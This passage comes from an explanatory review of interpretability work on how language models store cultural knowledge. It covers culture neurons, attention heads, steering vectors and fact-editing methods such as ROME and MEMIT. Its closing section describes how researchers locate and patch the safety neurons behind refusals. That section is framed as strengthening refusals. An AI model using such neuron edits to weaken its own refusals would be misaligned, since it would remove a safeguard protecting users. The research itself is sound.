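The list of neurons also depends heavily on the questions used to find them. Yamamoto and colleagues found 8,087 neurons in Gemma with BLEnD and 7,989 with NormAd's etiquette stories, but only 1,347 were on both lists. Two random lists of that size would share fewer than 60, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce, but small. Switching off the NormAd neurons still lowered the BLEnD score to 47.4%, and neurons found only with BLEnD affected the NormAd score. Many more neurons than either list contains seem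 to contribute to cultural answers.

### Neurons for a single country

An edit for Ethiopia should not change answers about other countries, so the company would prefer to edit neurons specific to one culture. Yamamoto and colleagues looked for such neurons for eight countries. They scored each neuron on one country's questions and kept it only if that score was at least half a standard deviation above the neuron's average score across BLEnD's 16 countries and regions. In Gemma 3 12B, this left 2,756 neurons for Mexico.

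When Yamamoto and colleagues switched off a country's neurons, that country's BLEnD score usually fell the most. They ranked the 16 places by how far their scores fell, largest drop first, and averaged the ranks over six models. When the Mexican neurons were switched off, Mexico had an average rank of 1.2 and Spain came next at 3.8. They conclude that related cultures share neurons.

The ranks for Spain are weak evidence for that conclusion. Spain was also the second most affected place when the researchers removed the Chinese neurons, with an average rank of 3.7, so its answers may simply be easy to disturb. The reverse comparison is better evidence, because Mexico ranked 4.3 when they removed the Spanish neurons and between 6 and 11 when they removed any other foreign country's neurons. Removing the Indonesian neurons affected West Java, which is part of Indonesia, almost as much as Indonesia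 as a whole. Related cultures therefore seem likely to share some neurons, so the company should check answers about Eritrea after an edit for Ethiopia.

The researchers also asked whether a single neuron indicates which culture a question is about. If so, a neuron for Iran should contribute to nearly every question about Iran. The highest-scoring neuron for Iran raised the probability of the correct answer on only 38% of questions about Iran, and it also contributed to questions about Azerbaijan. The highest-scoring culture neuron overall contributed to 29% of all questions, spread over many topics and countries. The neurons seem to carry pieces of knowledge, so the company is unlikely to find a single neuron it can strengthen to adapt the model to Ethiopian culture.

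### Why the two methods disagree

Using CAPE, Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues, using CULNIG, found them in the shallow and middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, nearly half of the neurons CULNIG selected were in seven MLP blocks between layers 7 and 14. Yamamoto and colleagues used this distribution to choose which layers to train, but a company that followed CAPE would choose very different ones.

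Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce CAPE's results on Gemma 3 12B. After they subtracted the language neurons, only 60 neurons remained for Danish culture and 80 for German. Switching these off barely changed perplexity, even on texts from the matching culture, and made no meaningful difference on BLEnD, CulturalBench or NormAd. The researchers suspect that most of the neurons CAPE selects before the subtraction are language neurons.

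The benchmark result is weak evidence on its own because the questions were in English, where a neuron for German or Persian would have little effect. The perplexity result is stronger evidence because it comes from repeating the original study's test. But Yamamoto and colleagues used the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, while Namazifard and Galke had used the version without that training. Other settings, such as text length, may also have differed.

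The two methods may also measure different things. Research on multilingual models suggests that early layers convert a text into a representation shared by all languages, middle layers work on its meaning, and upper layers turn the result back into a particular language. If so, a neuron that helps the model write typically Persian phrases would be near the output, and removing it would raise perplexity on Persian texts. A neuron that helps the model recall a Persian custom would come earlier and affect answers even in English. Nobody has yet settled this by measuring how CULNIG's neurons affect perplexity on the cultural texts. Because CULNIG was tested on answers, a company that wants correct answers has more reason to trust it.

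CULNIG's layers are also earlier than those in the patching experiments of Veselovsky and colleagues, where the country took effect at about layers 23 to 30 of 42. Both findings can be true, because the patching experiments replaced activations only at the last token of the prompt. The model could retrieve cultural knowledge at earlier tokens and then move it to the last one. Attention heads move information between tokens, so they are another possible target for an edit.

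### Heads that link people to cultural items

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) looked for heads that help a model act on a cultural association. In one of their questions, a festival is choosing between two equally experienced speakers for a talk on feng shui, a Chinese person and a white American. The model can pick one of them or answer "either". The benchmark they used counts the Chinese speaker as correct, but counts "either" as correct when the subject is neutral, such as cryptocurrency trading.

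They made 847 pairs of such questions. One question in each pair included the identity associated with the item, and the other replaced it with an unrelated one. For each question they calculated

S = ln[P(either) / P(one of the two people)]

and subtracted the score for the unrelated version from the score for the related version. A negative difference means that the association makes the model more willing to choose a person.

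To find candidate heads, the researchers measured how much attention each head paid from the words for an identity to the words for the item. They trained a simple classifier on these measurements to distinguish the two versions of a question, and kept the heads it relied on most consistently. Each model had two or three such heads, in layers 7 to 16. Blocking only the attention from the related identity to the item in those heads reduced the difference in S by 9–23% across eight models. Blocking the attention from the unrelated identity did not reduce the difference in the four instruction-tuned models, and none of 400 random sets of heads from the same layers had as large an effect.

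A reduction of this size changes the answers only a little. Suppose a model chooses a person 10% of the time without the association and 40% of the time with it. Cutting the difference in S by 13%, about the reduction for Gemma 2 9B, would lower the 40% to about 35%. The heads are part of the mechanism, but most of the effect remains without them.

Floro and Benedetto also asked the models directly which identity was most associated with each item. Gemma chose the associated identity in 89% of these questions, compared with 26% when it had to choose a speaker. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not use it when deciding. The models may also have learned to treat candidates equally, which many people would consider right here. The researchers leave that question open and add that the benchmark's identities and scenarios are mainly American. The experiment is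 better evidence of where an association enters a decision than that the decision is wrong.

### Neurons, heads or features

The company needs to edit parts that have as few other functions as possible. Attention heads are few and easy to test, but each one moves many kinds of information. Yamamoto and colleagues ablated attention neurons and MLP neurons separately and found that the MLP neurons mattered more for cultural questions. This fits earlier evidence that MLPs retrieve knowledge and attention moves information around the prompt.

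For years, many researchers doubted that single MLP neurons were a useful unit either. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and language models seemed to have many similar neurons. The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A model could use these directions for extra concepts, though they would interfere with each other somewhat.

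If superposition is common, researchers have to look for features, usually by training a sparse autoencoder. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, propose factorizing the matrix of MLP activations instead. Both methods estimate features as directions in activation space, so a company that wants a lasting edit still has to work out which weights to change.

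Several research groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model with MLP neurons takes no more active parts than describing it with sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. In October, the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the dispute much more widely known. In it, he withdrew the interpretation of the image model that he had helped to establish. He now thinks that most neurons with several apparent functions have grown from one concept into related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

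Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and the two can have different functions. He warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single function.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in those blocks for every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make it fire. However, the passages used for comparison were random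 text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a research programme run by Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

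Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the October essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings can be explained by anyone. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. These reactions came before the November measurements, which partly address the complaint about missing evidence but reveal little about how much of a whole model anyone understands.

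*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives a more specific reply, based on model size. It repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Even if every neuron in a large model is readable, someone tracing one answer about Ethiopian food has far more of them to read than in a small model.

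Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, which has to carry much more information, but not into the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, a company could edit neurons with fairly little effect on other concepts, while adding a steering vector to the residual stream would be more likely to disturb them.

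The dispute has limited importance for a cultural edit because a readable neuron can still serve several purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its output is easy to understand, and it adds only one thing at a time. But changing that output to correct a fact about the Bible would also affect answers about the program. Readable neurons would help the company check whether a selected neuron adds Ethiopian dishes or just words for food. The company would still have to test what else depends on that neuron.

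### What ablation can show

Ablation identifies the parts a model needs for its correct answers, but it is less useful for fixing the wrong ones. Increasing a neuron's activation only adds more of the same vector to the residual stream. If a neuron makes "injera" more likely when somebody asks about Ethiopian food, strengthening it could help with questions whose answer is injera but produce a wrong answer to a question about children's snacks.

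The binding heads show how different the two directions can be. Floro and Benedetto multiplied the contribution they had previously blocked by a factor α, where α = 0 removes it and α = 1 leaves the model unchanged. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on cultural and on neutral questions.

| Model | α = 0, cultural | α = 3, cultural | α = 3, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −4.5 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
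| Mistral Nemo 12B | −2.2 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −2.3 | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.5 | +1.3 | −1.7 |

Removing the contribution hurt performance in all four models. Tripling it gave small gains in three of them, but in Llama the loss on neutral questions exceeded the gain on cultural ones. At α = 5, Llama gained 2.2 points on cultural questions and lost 5.0 on neutral ones, because it began to favor one identity where none was relevant. Neither CAPE nor CULNIG tested the effect of strengthening the selected neurons.

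An ablation that has little effect is also hard to interpret. If two neurons can each produce the correct answer alone, switching off either one changes nothing, and the gradient may be close to zero for both. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part, which is one reason Floro and Benedetto think their heads may matter more than the 9–23% suggests. A neuron that looks unimportant may therefore still be a good one to edit. Similarly, Nur'aini and colleagues found that training random heads worked almost as well as training the heads their model depended on.

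Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. Setting an activation to zero may put the model in a state that doesn't normally occur, and some of the damage then comes from this disruption rather than from losing the neuron's contribution. Ablating the same number of random neurons for comparison accounts for part of this effect, but those neurons may be less active than the selected ones, so zeroing them may disrupt the model less. Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing an activation with its average value instead of zero, as Floro and Benedetto did in a smaller experiment on MLP neurons.

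Choosing neurons by their output may be a better way to find ones worth strengthening. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by the texts that activated them and by their output, then used the output vectors to steer open models. This worked about as well as steering methods that require training. They did not try to correct cultural answers, but the Ethiopian company could try the same approach. It could use CULNIG to list neurons that contribute to answers about Ethiopia, keep the ones whose output fits the correct answers, and strengthen them while the model answers questions that were not used to find them.

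## Changing how a model handles a culture

The Ethiopian company has to choose neurons before it can strengthen them. To make a steering vector, it needs only pairs of prompts that differ in culture, but the vector's effect is temporary. For a lasting change, the company has to rewrite the model's weights, and researchers developed most weight-editing methods to correct single facts.

### The arithmetic of steering

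Suppose the company has n pairs of prompts. In each pair, aᵢ⁺ is the activation at a chosen layer when the prompt names Ethiopia, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation when the same prompt names the United States. The steering vector v is the average difference:

v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out in the average, while those the pairs share remain. The company then adds βv to the residual stream, where β is again the strength.

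Imagine a residual stream with only two dimensions. The first is higher the more Ethiopian the context is, and the second is positive for food and negative for sport. The company uses two pairs of prompts:

| Prompt | Naming Ethiopia | Naming the United States |
|---|---|---|
| School lunch | (5, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Evening meal | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |

The vector is (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). Its second number is 1 only because the Ethiopian prompts happened to produce slightly more activation for food.

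Suppose a user asks about snacks without naming a country, and the stream is (1, 4). With β = 1 it moves to (4, 5), which is as Ethiopian as the average Ethiopian prompt and still about food. A question about sport moves from (1, −4) to (4, −3) and is still about sport. With β = 10, the two questions move to (31, 14) and (31, 6), so the accidental part of the vector has turned the sport question into one about food.

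Strong steering also makes the two questions hard to tell apart. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Between the streams for these two questions, it is −0.88 without steering, 0.03 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 10. A model steered as strongly as β = 10 would give nearly the same answer to both.

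Real models behave similarly. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, steered a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters towards various human values. Its accuracy peaked at strengths of about 15 to 20 and then fell. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found that the effect of their vectors levelled off at strengths of 0.5 to 0.6. The two ranges aren't comparable, because a longer vector needs a smaller β. The company would have to find the right strength for its own vector and check that the model still answers the question it was asked.

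### Building a vector from features

An averaged difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including accidental differences like the one above. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep only the parts that are informative about culture, using the features of sparse autoencoders. They assembled 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries, about half from a collection of web text and the rest written by GPT-4.1.

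For each statement, they recorded the highest activation of each feature on any token. They then calculated the mutual information between a feature's activation A and the country C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c))]

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation narrows down the country. If there are equally many statements about each of three countries, a feature for breakfast that is active equally often in all three has zero mutual information. A feature for rice that is active in every statement about Japan and in no others has 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of the three countries.

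The researchers kept the features with the most mutual information and averaged their activations over each country's statements. They call the resulting list of averages the country's Cultural Embedding. To steer towards Thailand, they subtracted the average embedding of the other 21 countries from Thailand's. If δⱼ is the difference for feature j and dⱼ is that feature's direction in the residual stream, the steering vector is

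v = Σ δⱼdⱼ

They made one such vector for each layer and added them throughout the model, or at every fourth layer where memory was short.

GPT-4.1's statements omitted country names by design. When the researchers used only the web statements, which all named the country, 14% of the features they selected in Gemma 2 2B came from the first layer, where features mostly respond to particular words. When they also used GPT-4.1's statements, the share was 0.2%.

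They tested Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on the writing prompts of Veselovsky and colleagues. Two language models compared each steered response with one from an unsteered model given a cultural prompt, such as "I am from Thailand". If the two judges disagreed, the result was a tie. In the best setup, with Gemma 2 9B, steering alone won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. It won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of its cultural references. Combining steering with the cultural prompt raised the win rates against the prompt alone to 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

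The comparison favoured steering in several ways. For each country, the researchers picked the smallest strength at which the steered responses outscored the prompted ones, provided the text stayed reasonably fluent. The prompt was also a weak baseline, since it only mentioned where the user came from. Asking for lesser-known local details might have narrowed the gap in rarity. Because both judges were language models, an obscure reference could have scored well even if it was wrong.

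Results also varied by country. On faithfulness, steering for Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, while steering for Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Egyptian vector holds relevant knowledge but does not identify the country clearly enough alone. Egypt was the only African country in the study because the researchers required at least 500 statements per country in the web collection. Thailand's results are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work for Ethiopia.

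The researchers also used the embeddings to measure which culture a response resembled most. When no country was mentioned, 33% of Gemma's responses were closest to the United States and 27% to the United Kingdom. On an index where 0 means all 22 countries appear equally often, the model scored 0.33. Naming the country lowered this to 0.12, and steering lowered it to 0.05. Part of the drop from steering is automatic, because steering adds the same features that the index measures.

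It is unclear whether the autoencoder improves the steering itself. Khanuja and colleagues did not compare their vectors with plain averaged differences, but Abootorabi and colleagues made that comparison for values. A Qwen model chose the answer expressing the target value 11.7 percentage points more often when steered with plain averages, and 10.0 points more often with a method using autoencoder features. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 17.6 and 19.9 points, respectively.

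An advantage of the features is that people can inspect them. In Gemma, the features most specific to Russia concerned sanctions and international politics, and a prominent one for Turkey represented Middle Eastern cuisine in general. A company could remove such features before building its vector, though the researchers did not test whether that improves the responses.

### Steering values without naming a country

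Values are harder to steer than recipes because it is hard to tell which values a model has. When Dang and colleagues put survey questions directly to small open models, Llama refused to answer 10–30% of the time, and 40% of Qwen's ratings were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. The researchers therefore turned the questions into dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about how important religion is became a dilemma in which a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan.

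The dilemmas cover two dimensions that researchers use to summarise the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. If z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for the two options before it turns them into probabilities, its position on a dilemma is

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

A value near 1 means the model leans towards the secular or self-expressive option. The researchers wrote 600 dilemmas with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using half to build the vectors and the other half for testing. They checked the format with 65 people in Vietnam, whose choices matched their own survey answers to a statistically significant degree on six of the ten topics.

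For each dilemma, the researchers ran the model on the situation followed by each of the two options in turn. They averaged the differences between the paired runs to get a vector for the dimension, without referring to any country. To adapt the model to Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, they then chose the vector strength that brought it closest to that country's survey averages. Combining the vector with a prompt describing a typical person from the country brought all three models closer to the survey averages than either method alone.

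The vectors also moved the models along the dimension they were not meant to change. This unintended movement was 0.72 to 0.81 times as large as the intended movement. In Gemma, a shift of one unit towards secular values came with a shift of 0.77 units along the other dimension.

In principle, a developer could cancel the side effect by using both vectors. Suppose each vector moves the other dimension by 0.77 in the same direction and the effects simply add up. To move the model one unit towards secular values and nowhere else, the developer would have to add about 2.5 times the first vector and subtract 1.9 times the second:

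2.5 − 0.77 × 1.9 ≈ 1

0.77 × 2.5 − 1.9 ≈ 0

But the effect of these vectors levels off as their strength grows, so the model may never reach that point. A country that is unusually secular for its level of self-expression would be hard to target.

Steering also cost some general knowledge. The table gives accuracy (%) on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

| Setting | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
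|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.5 | 73.4 | 60.8 |
| Detailed country prompt | 59.8 | 71.9 | 56.2 |
| Vector alone | 56.1 | 70.7 | 56.4 |
| Prompt and vector | 57.5 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

In Gemma, the prompt alone lowered performance as much as the vector alone. The losses are modest, but the models are small and the test includes no open-ended writing, which is most of what a chatbot does.

### Whether related values move together

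The two survey dimensions are also correlated among countries, at 0.47. A vector that moves both may therefore have picked up a real connection between the values. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this idea in more detail, using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. With 20 values, each step around the circle is 18 degrees, so the theory predicts a similarity of

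T = cos(18° × k)

for two values k steps apart. That gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites.

The researchers built a steering vector for each value from pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. They then compared the similarities between the vectors with the predicted similarities. In the Qwen model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.51 for vectors made from autoencoder features and 0.46 for plain averages, compared with 0.22 for the raw activations. It was 0.12 or less for three methods that optimise a vector directly for the desired answers.

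In Qwen, some of these optimised vectors increased the choice of the target value nearly as much as averaging did. The difference appeared only when the researchers steered towards one value and measured the other 19. Methods whose vectors fitted the theory better also tended to favour compatible values over opposed ones. This pattern is relative, because the researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change, so an opposed value could still have risen, but by less than the others.

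The fit was weaker in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, the kind of model chatbots use. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for the feature-based vectors and from 0.46 to 0.24 for plain averages.

These linked effects can help or hurt, depending on the population the company wants to match. If Ethiopians who value tradition more also value conformity more, a vector that raises both will bring the model closer to them. If their values combine differently from what the theory predicts, the same vector will introduce errors on questions the company may never have tested.

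### When a feature predicts the answer but barely changes it

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found in *The Culture Within* that strengthening the feature that best predicts a behaviour can fail almost completely to change that behaviour.

Researchers studied what models do when a prompt contains a false statement about a custom. For example, people in Indonesia generally do not open a gift as soon as they receive it. The prompt says that they do, then asks what a host in Indonesia should do with a present. The researchers had a language model write 9,261 such scenarios for 75 countries, based on a reference guide to national customs. They counted an answer as resisting the false statement if it followed the real custom.

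With only the country named, 58% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B followed the real custom, as did 63% from Gemma 3 12B and 75% from Qwen 3.5 27B. Adding the false statement lowered these figures to 18%, 16% and 43%.

A model's activations predicted whether it would resist. For Qwen, a probe that read them just before the answer began ranked a randomly chosen resisting case above a randomly chosen non-resisting one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single autoencoder feature in layer 34 or later did this 83% to 87% of the time. The researchers then switched the layer-34 feature on and off while Qwen wrote 200 answers, and compared the effect with that of other interventions.

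| Intervention | Model | Resisting before (%) | Resisting after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the feature off | Qwen | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Switching the feature on | Qwen | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Switching it on at triple strength | Qwen | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Erasing the false custom before layer 24 | Qwen | 47.0 | 76.5 |
| Blocking attention to it in layers 18–23 | Gemma | 14.2 | 59.0 |
| Blocking attention to it in layers 12–15 | Llama | 18.0 | 47.0 |
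| Adding a sentence of doubt from the user | Qwen | 48.0 | 91.0 |

The gain of about three points from switching the feature on could be due to chance. Changing features altered the wording of at least 83% of the answers but rarely changed which custom they recommended.

One reason a direction can predict a model's answer without controlling it is that many directions can carry the same information. Suppose 20 directions each have the value +1 when the model is about to resist and −1 when it is about to comply, and later layers use their average. Any one of these directions is enough to predict the answer perfectly. But flipping one from −1 to +1 only moves the average from −1 to −0.9, so the model still complies. Arif and colleagues explain their result in a similar way.

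The same example suggests why averaged differences steer better than single features. Resisting and complying prompts differ by 2 along each of the 20 directions, so the steering vector contains all of them, and adding it once flips the average to +1. The Cultural Embeddings also combine many features. Arif and colleagues did not try an averaged vector on false customs, so it is unknown how much it would have helped.

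The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Erasing the false custom from Qwen's activations before layer 24 raised resistance by about 30 points, but erasing it after layer 36 raised it by only 7.5, because much of the custom's influence had already reached the rest of the model. The feature in layer 34 may largely record a choice that earlier layers have made, rather than cause it. Some features that a probe relies on may have no influence on later layers, as Tiwari and colleagues found for judgements of truth.

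The interventions that did work aren't ready to use. Blocking a model's attention to a stated custom also removes the benefit when the custom is true. With a true custom in the prompt, Llama and Gemma each gave the right answer over 90% of the time, but blocking attention to the custom lowered this to 58% for Llama and 68% for Gemma. A company would need to know which statements were false before it blocked them.

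Retraining worked better in this case. The researchers trained LoRA-style adapters on examples in which the right response corrects a false custom. The models then resisted false customs in 85–93% of answers, even for countries that were not in the training data, but they also followed true customs 5 to 7 percentage points less often. Training on examples that contained only a country and the correct advice reduced resistance, from 17% to 6% in Llama.

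For the Ethiopian company, these results matter most if it gives its chatbot documents about local customs. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, no model resisted it in more than 8% of its answers. The chatbot would therefore repeat most errors in the documents, even where it would have answered correctly without them.

### Rewriting a stored fact

Steering can't bring out an answer the model doesn't know, so the company may want to write the answer into the weights. The classic method is ROME (rank-one model editing), from 2022. *COMPKE* (2025) says that ROME uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the MLP layer that encodes a fact, and then makes a rank-one change to that layer.

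To see what this does, put the output vectors of the layer's neurons side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and write the neurons' activations as a list s. The MLP then adds Ws to the residual stream. Let s* be the activations when the model reads the subject of the fact, and let o* be an output that makes the new answer likely, which the editor finds by optimisation. The smallest change to W that produces o* is

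W′ = W + (o* − Ws*)s*ᵀ / (s*ᵀs*)

The change is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. If the model reads the same subject again, W′s* works out to exactly o*. For any other text with activations s, the output changes by

(o* − Ws*) × (s*ᵀs) / (s*ᵀs*)

The last fraction measures how much the two sets of activations overlap. If a question about Eritrean snacks has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited question about Ethiopian ones, it receives 60% of the change, whether or not the new answer is true in Eritrea. ROME's full formula reduces this spillover by accounting for which activations are common in ordinary text.

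ROME makes one edit at a time, and *AnyEdit* (2025) notes that it is not designed for large numbers of them. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts, according to *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026). A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to protect what the model already knows, as *EvoEdit* (2025) explains. It multiplies the change by a matrix P chosen so that Ps = 0 for the activations s of the facts to keep. Those facts then produce the same output as before, as long as the editor included them when calculating P.

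### Customs and values are not single facts

These methods suit a statement such as "the capital of Ethiopia is Addis Ababa", which has one subject and one correct answer. MEMIT could easily make enough edits to cover the company's 86 questions that the chatbot failed even with the country named. But a question about what children eat as a snack has several correct answers, which may depend on the region, the season or whether the family is fasting. An edit that makes one answer more likely would improve the company's score on that question but might make the chatbot give everyone the same answer.

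The edit also works only if the subject appears in the text. If the company stores the new answer under "Ethiopian children", a user who asks in Amharic what children eat may not trigger it, because the question doesn't mention Ethiopia. A fact edit therefore doesn't close the gap between asking with and without the country named. The company could write a separate edit for the Amharic wording, but an Amharic speaker living in Washington might then get the wrong answer.

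A norm can apply in situations that its wording doesn't mention. If it is impolite in Egypt to empty one's plate, a model should consider this when it advises a guest who is still hungry or a host who wonders whether the food was good. Editing the model's statement of this norm does not ensure that it will apply the norm in those situations. The company would have to test the edit on stories that the editor had not used, like those in NormAd.

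The method is even less suited to values, because a single new output cannot represent a range of opinion. Steering suits them better because it shifts the probabilities of many answers at once, although Dang and colleagues aimed only to match the country's average.

There is little evidence on editing a model's knowledge of customs. Yamamoto and colleagues propose using MEMIT or AlphaEdit on the MLP blocks with the most culture neurons, but leave testing this to future work. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers editing in models that process images as well as text. Until someone tests such edits on text about customs, there is better evidence for putting the information in the prompt. Arif and colleagues found that 93–96% of answers were right when the prompt stated both the country and the true custom.

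### Training around the culture neurons

Companies also retrain models for reasons unrelated to culture, and this may damage the models' cultural knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether they could use their map of culture neurons to prevent this. They trained Gemma 3 12B on two English language tasks, MRPC and QNLI. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

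They updated only about 10% of the model's weights in each version. In one, they chose the blocks with the most culture neurons, which were all MLP blocks in the shallow to middle layers. In the other, they chose blocks with no culture neurons, mainly attention blocks near the input and both attention and MLP blocks near the output. They trained for 600 steps and tested the model every 200 steps.

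Both versions improved at the task they were trained on. But training the culture-heavy blocks lowered the scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench, while training the other parts hardly affected them. A developer who wants to teach the model a new language task can therefore preserve more of its cultural knowledge by training the other parts.

This protects the cultural knowledge a model already has. Neither version was meant to add more, and a chatbot that gave American answers about Ethiopian snacks before the training would still give them afterwards.

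The experiment also can't show that the culture neurons caused the difference. The two sets of weights differ in depth and type, and MLP blocks in the shallow to middle layers may hold many kinds of knowledge. Training them could have damaged the model's knowledge of chemistry just as much. A fairer comparison would train MLP blocks at similar depths that contain few culture neurons, and also test knowledge unrelated to culture.

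Yamamoto and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, almost the opposite procedure for adding knowledge. A developer would train inside the culture-heavy blocks but update only the neurons that their method had not selected, so that the model could learn new customs without overwriting the old ones.

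## Changing safety behaviour, in English and in other languages

The Ethiopian company also needs its chatbot to refuse harmful requests in Amharic without turning away harmless ones. Researchers have made more progress editing refusals than editing cultural knowledge, and have trained, rescaled and rewritten small groups of neurons to change what a model refuses. Most of their tests were in English, so the company needs to know whether the edits work and whether they also work in other languages.

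### Finding safety neurons

Safety neurons contribute strongly to a model's recognising and refusing harmful requests. One way to find them is to compare a model before and after safety training, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, did with three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their safety training only rescaled activations and left each neuron's weights alone, so they could compare the same neuron in both versions. They let the version without safety training answer a prompt, then ran both versions on the resulting text. If a and b are a neuron's activations in the two versions at one token of the answer, the neuron's change score is

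S = √(mean of (a − b)²)

Differences of 0, 3 and 4 over three tokens, for example, give a score of √(25/3), or about 2.9.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the highest-scoring neurons matter. Because a refusal is many words long, they repeated the patching for each new token. They ran the safety-trained version, copied the activations of the chosen neurons into the other version, and used that version to generate the token. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total depending on the model, restored more than 90% of the safety-trained version's performance. Copying random neurons' activations from the same layers had no effect.

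The 90% figure depends on how the improvement is measured. A separate model scored the answers, and lower scores meant safer answers. On one test, patching moved Gemma from −8.2 to −12.6, while the safety-trained version scored −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the target, but patching closed only 81% of the gap. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it closed 71–82% of the gap in the three models. The method needs a safe version of the model to copy from, so it shows where safety training had its effect but can't make an unsafe model safe on its own.

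A developer with only one version of a model can instead compare its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded each neuron's highest activation on any token of a prompt and trained a linear probe in every layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They kept the neurons whose probe weight was at least three standard deviations above the layer's average. This finds neurons that respond to dangerous subjects, whether or not they lead to a refusal. For example, a neuron for explosives would fire on both a request for bomb instructions and a question about mining. The harmless prompts were general reasoning questions, which rarely involve dangerous subjects, so the comparison could hardly distinguish neurons that lead to a refusal from those that only respond to the subject.

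Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, used ablation. They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. If h(x) is a layer's output for prompt x, and h₋ₙ(x) is its output with neuron n switched off, the neuron's importance is the length of the difference:

importance = ‖h₋ₙ(x) − h(x)‖

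They kept neurons whose importance exceeded a threshold for every harmful prompt in their collection. These made up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

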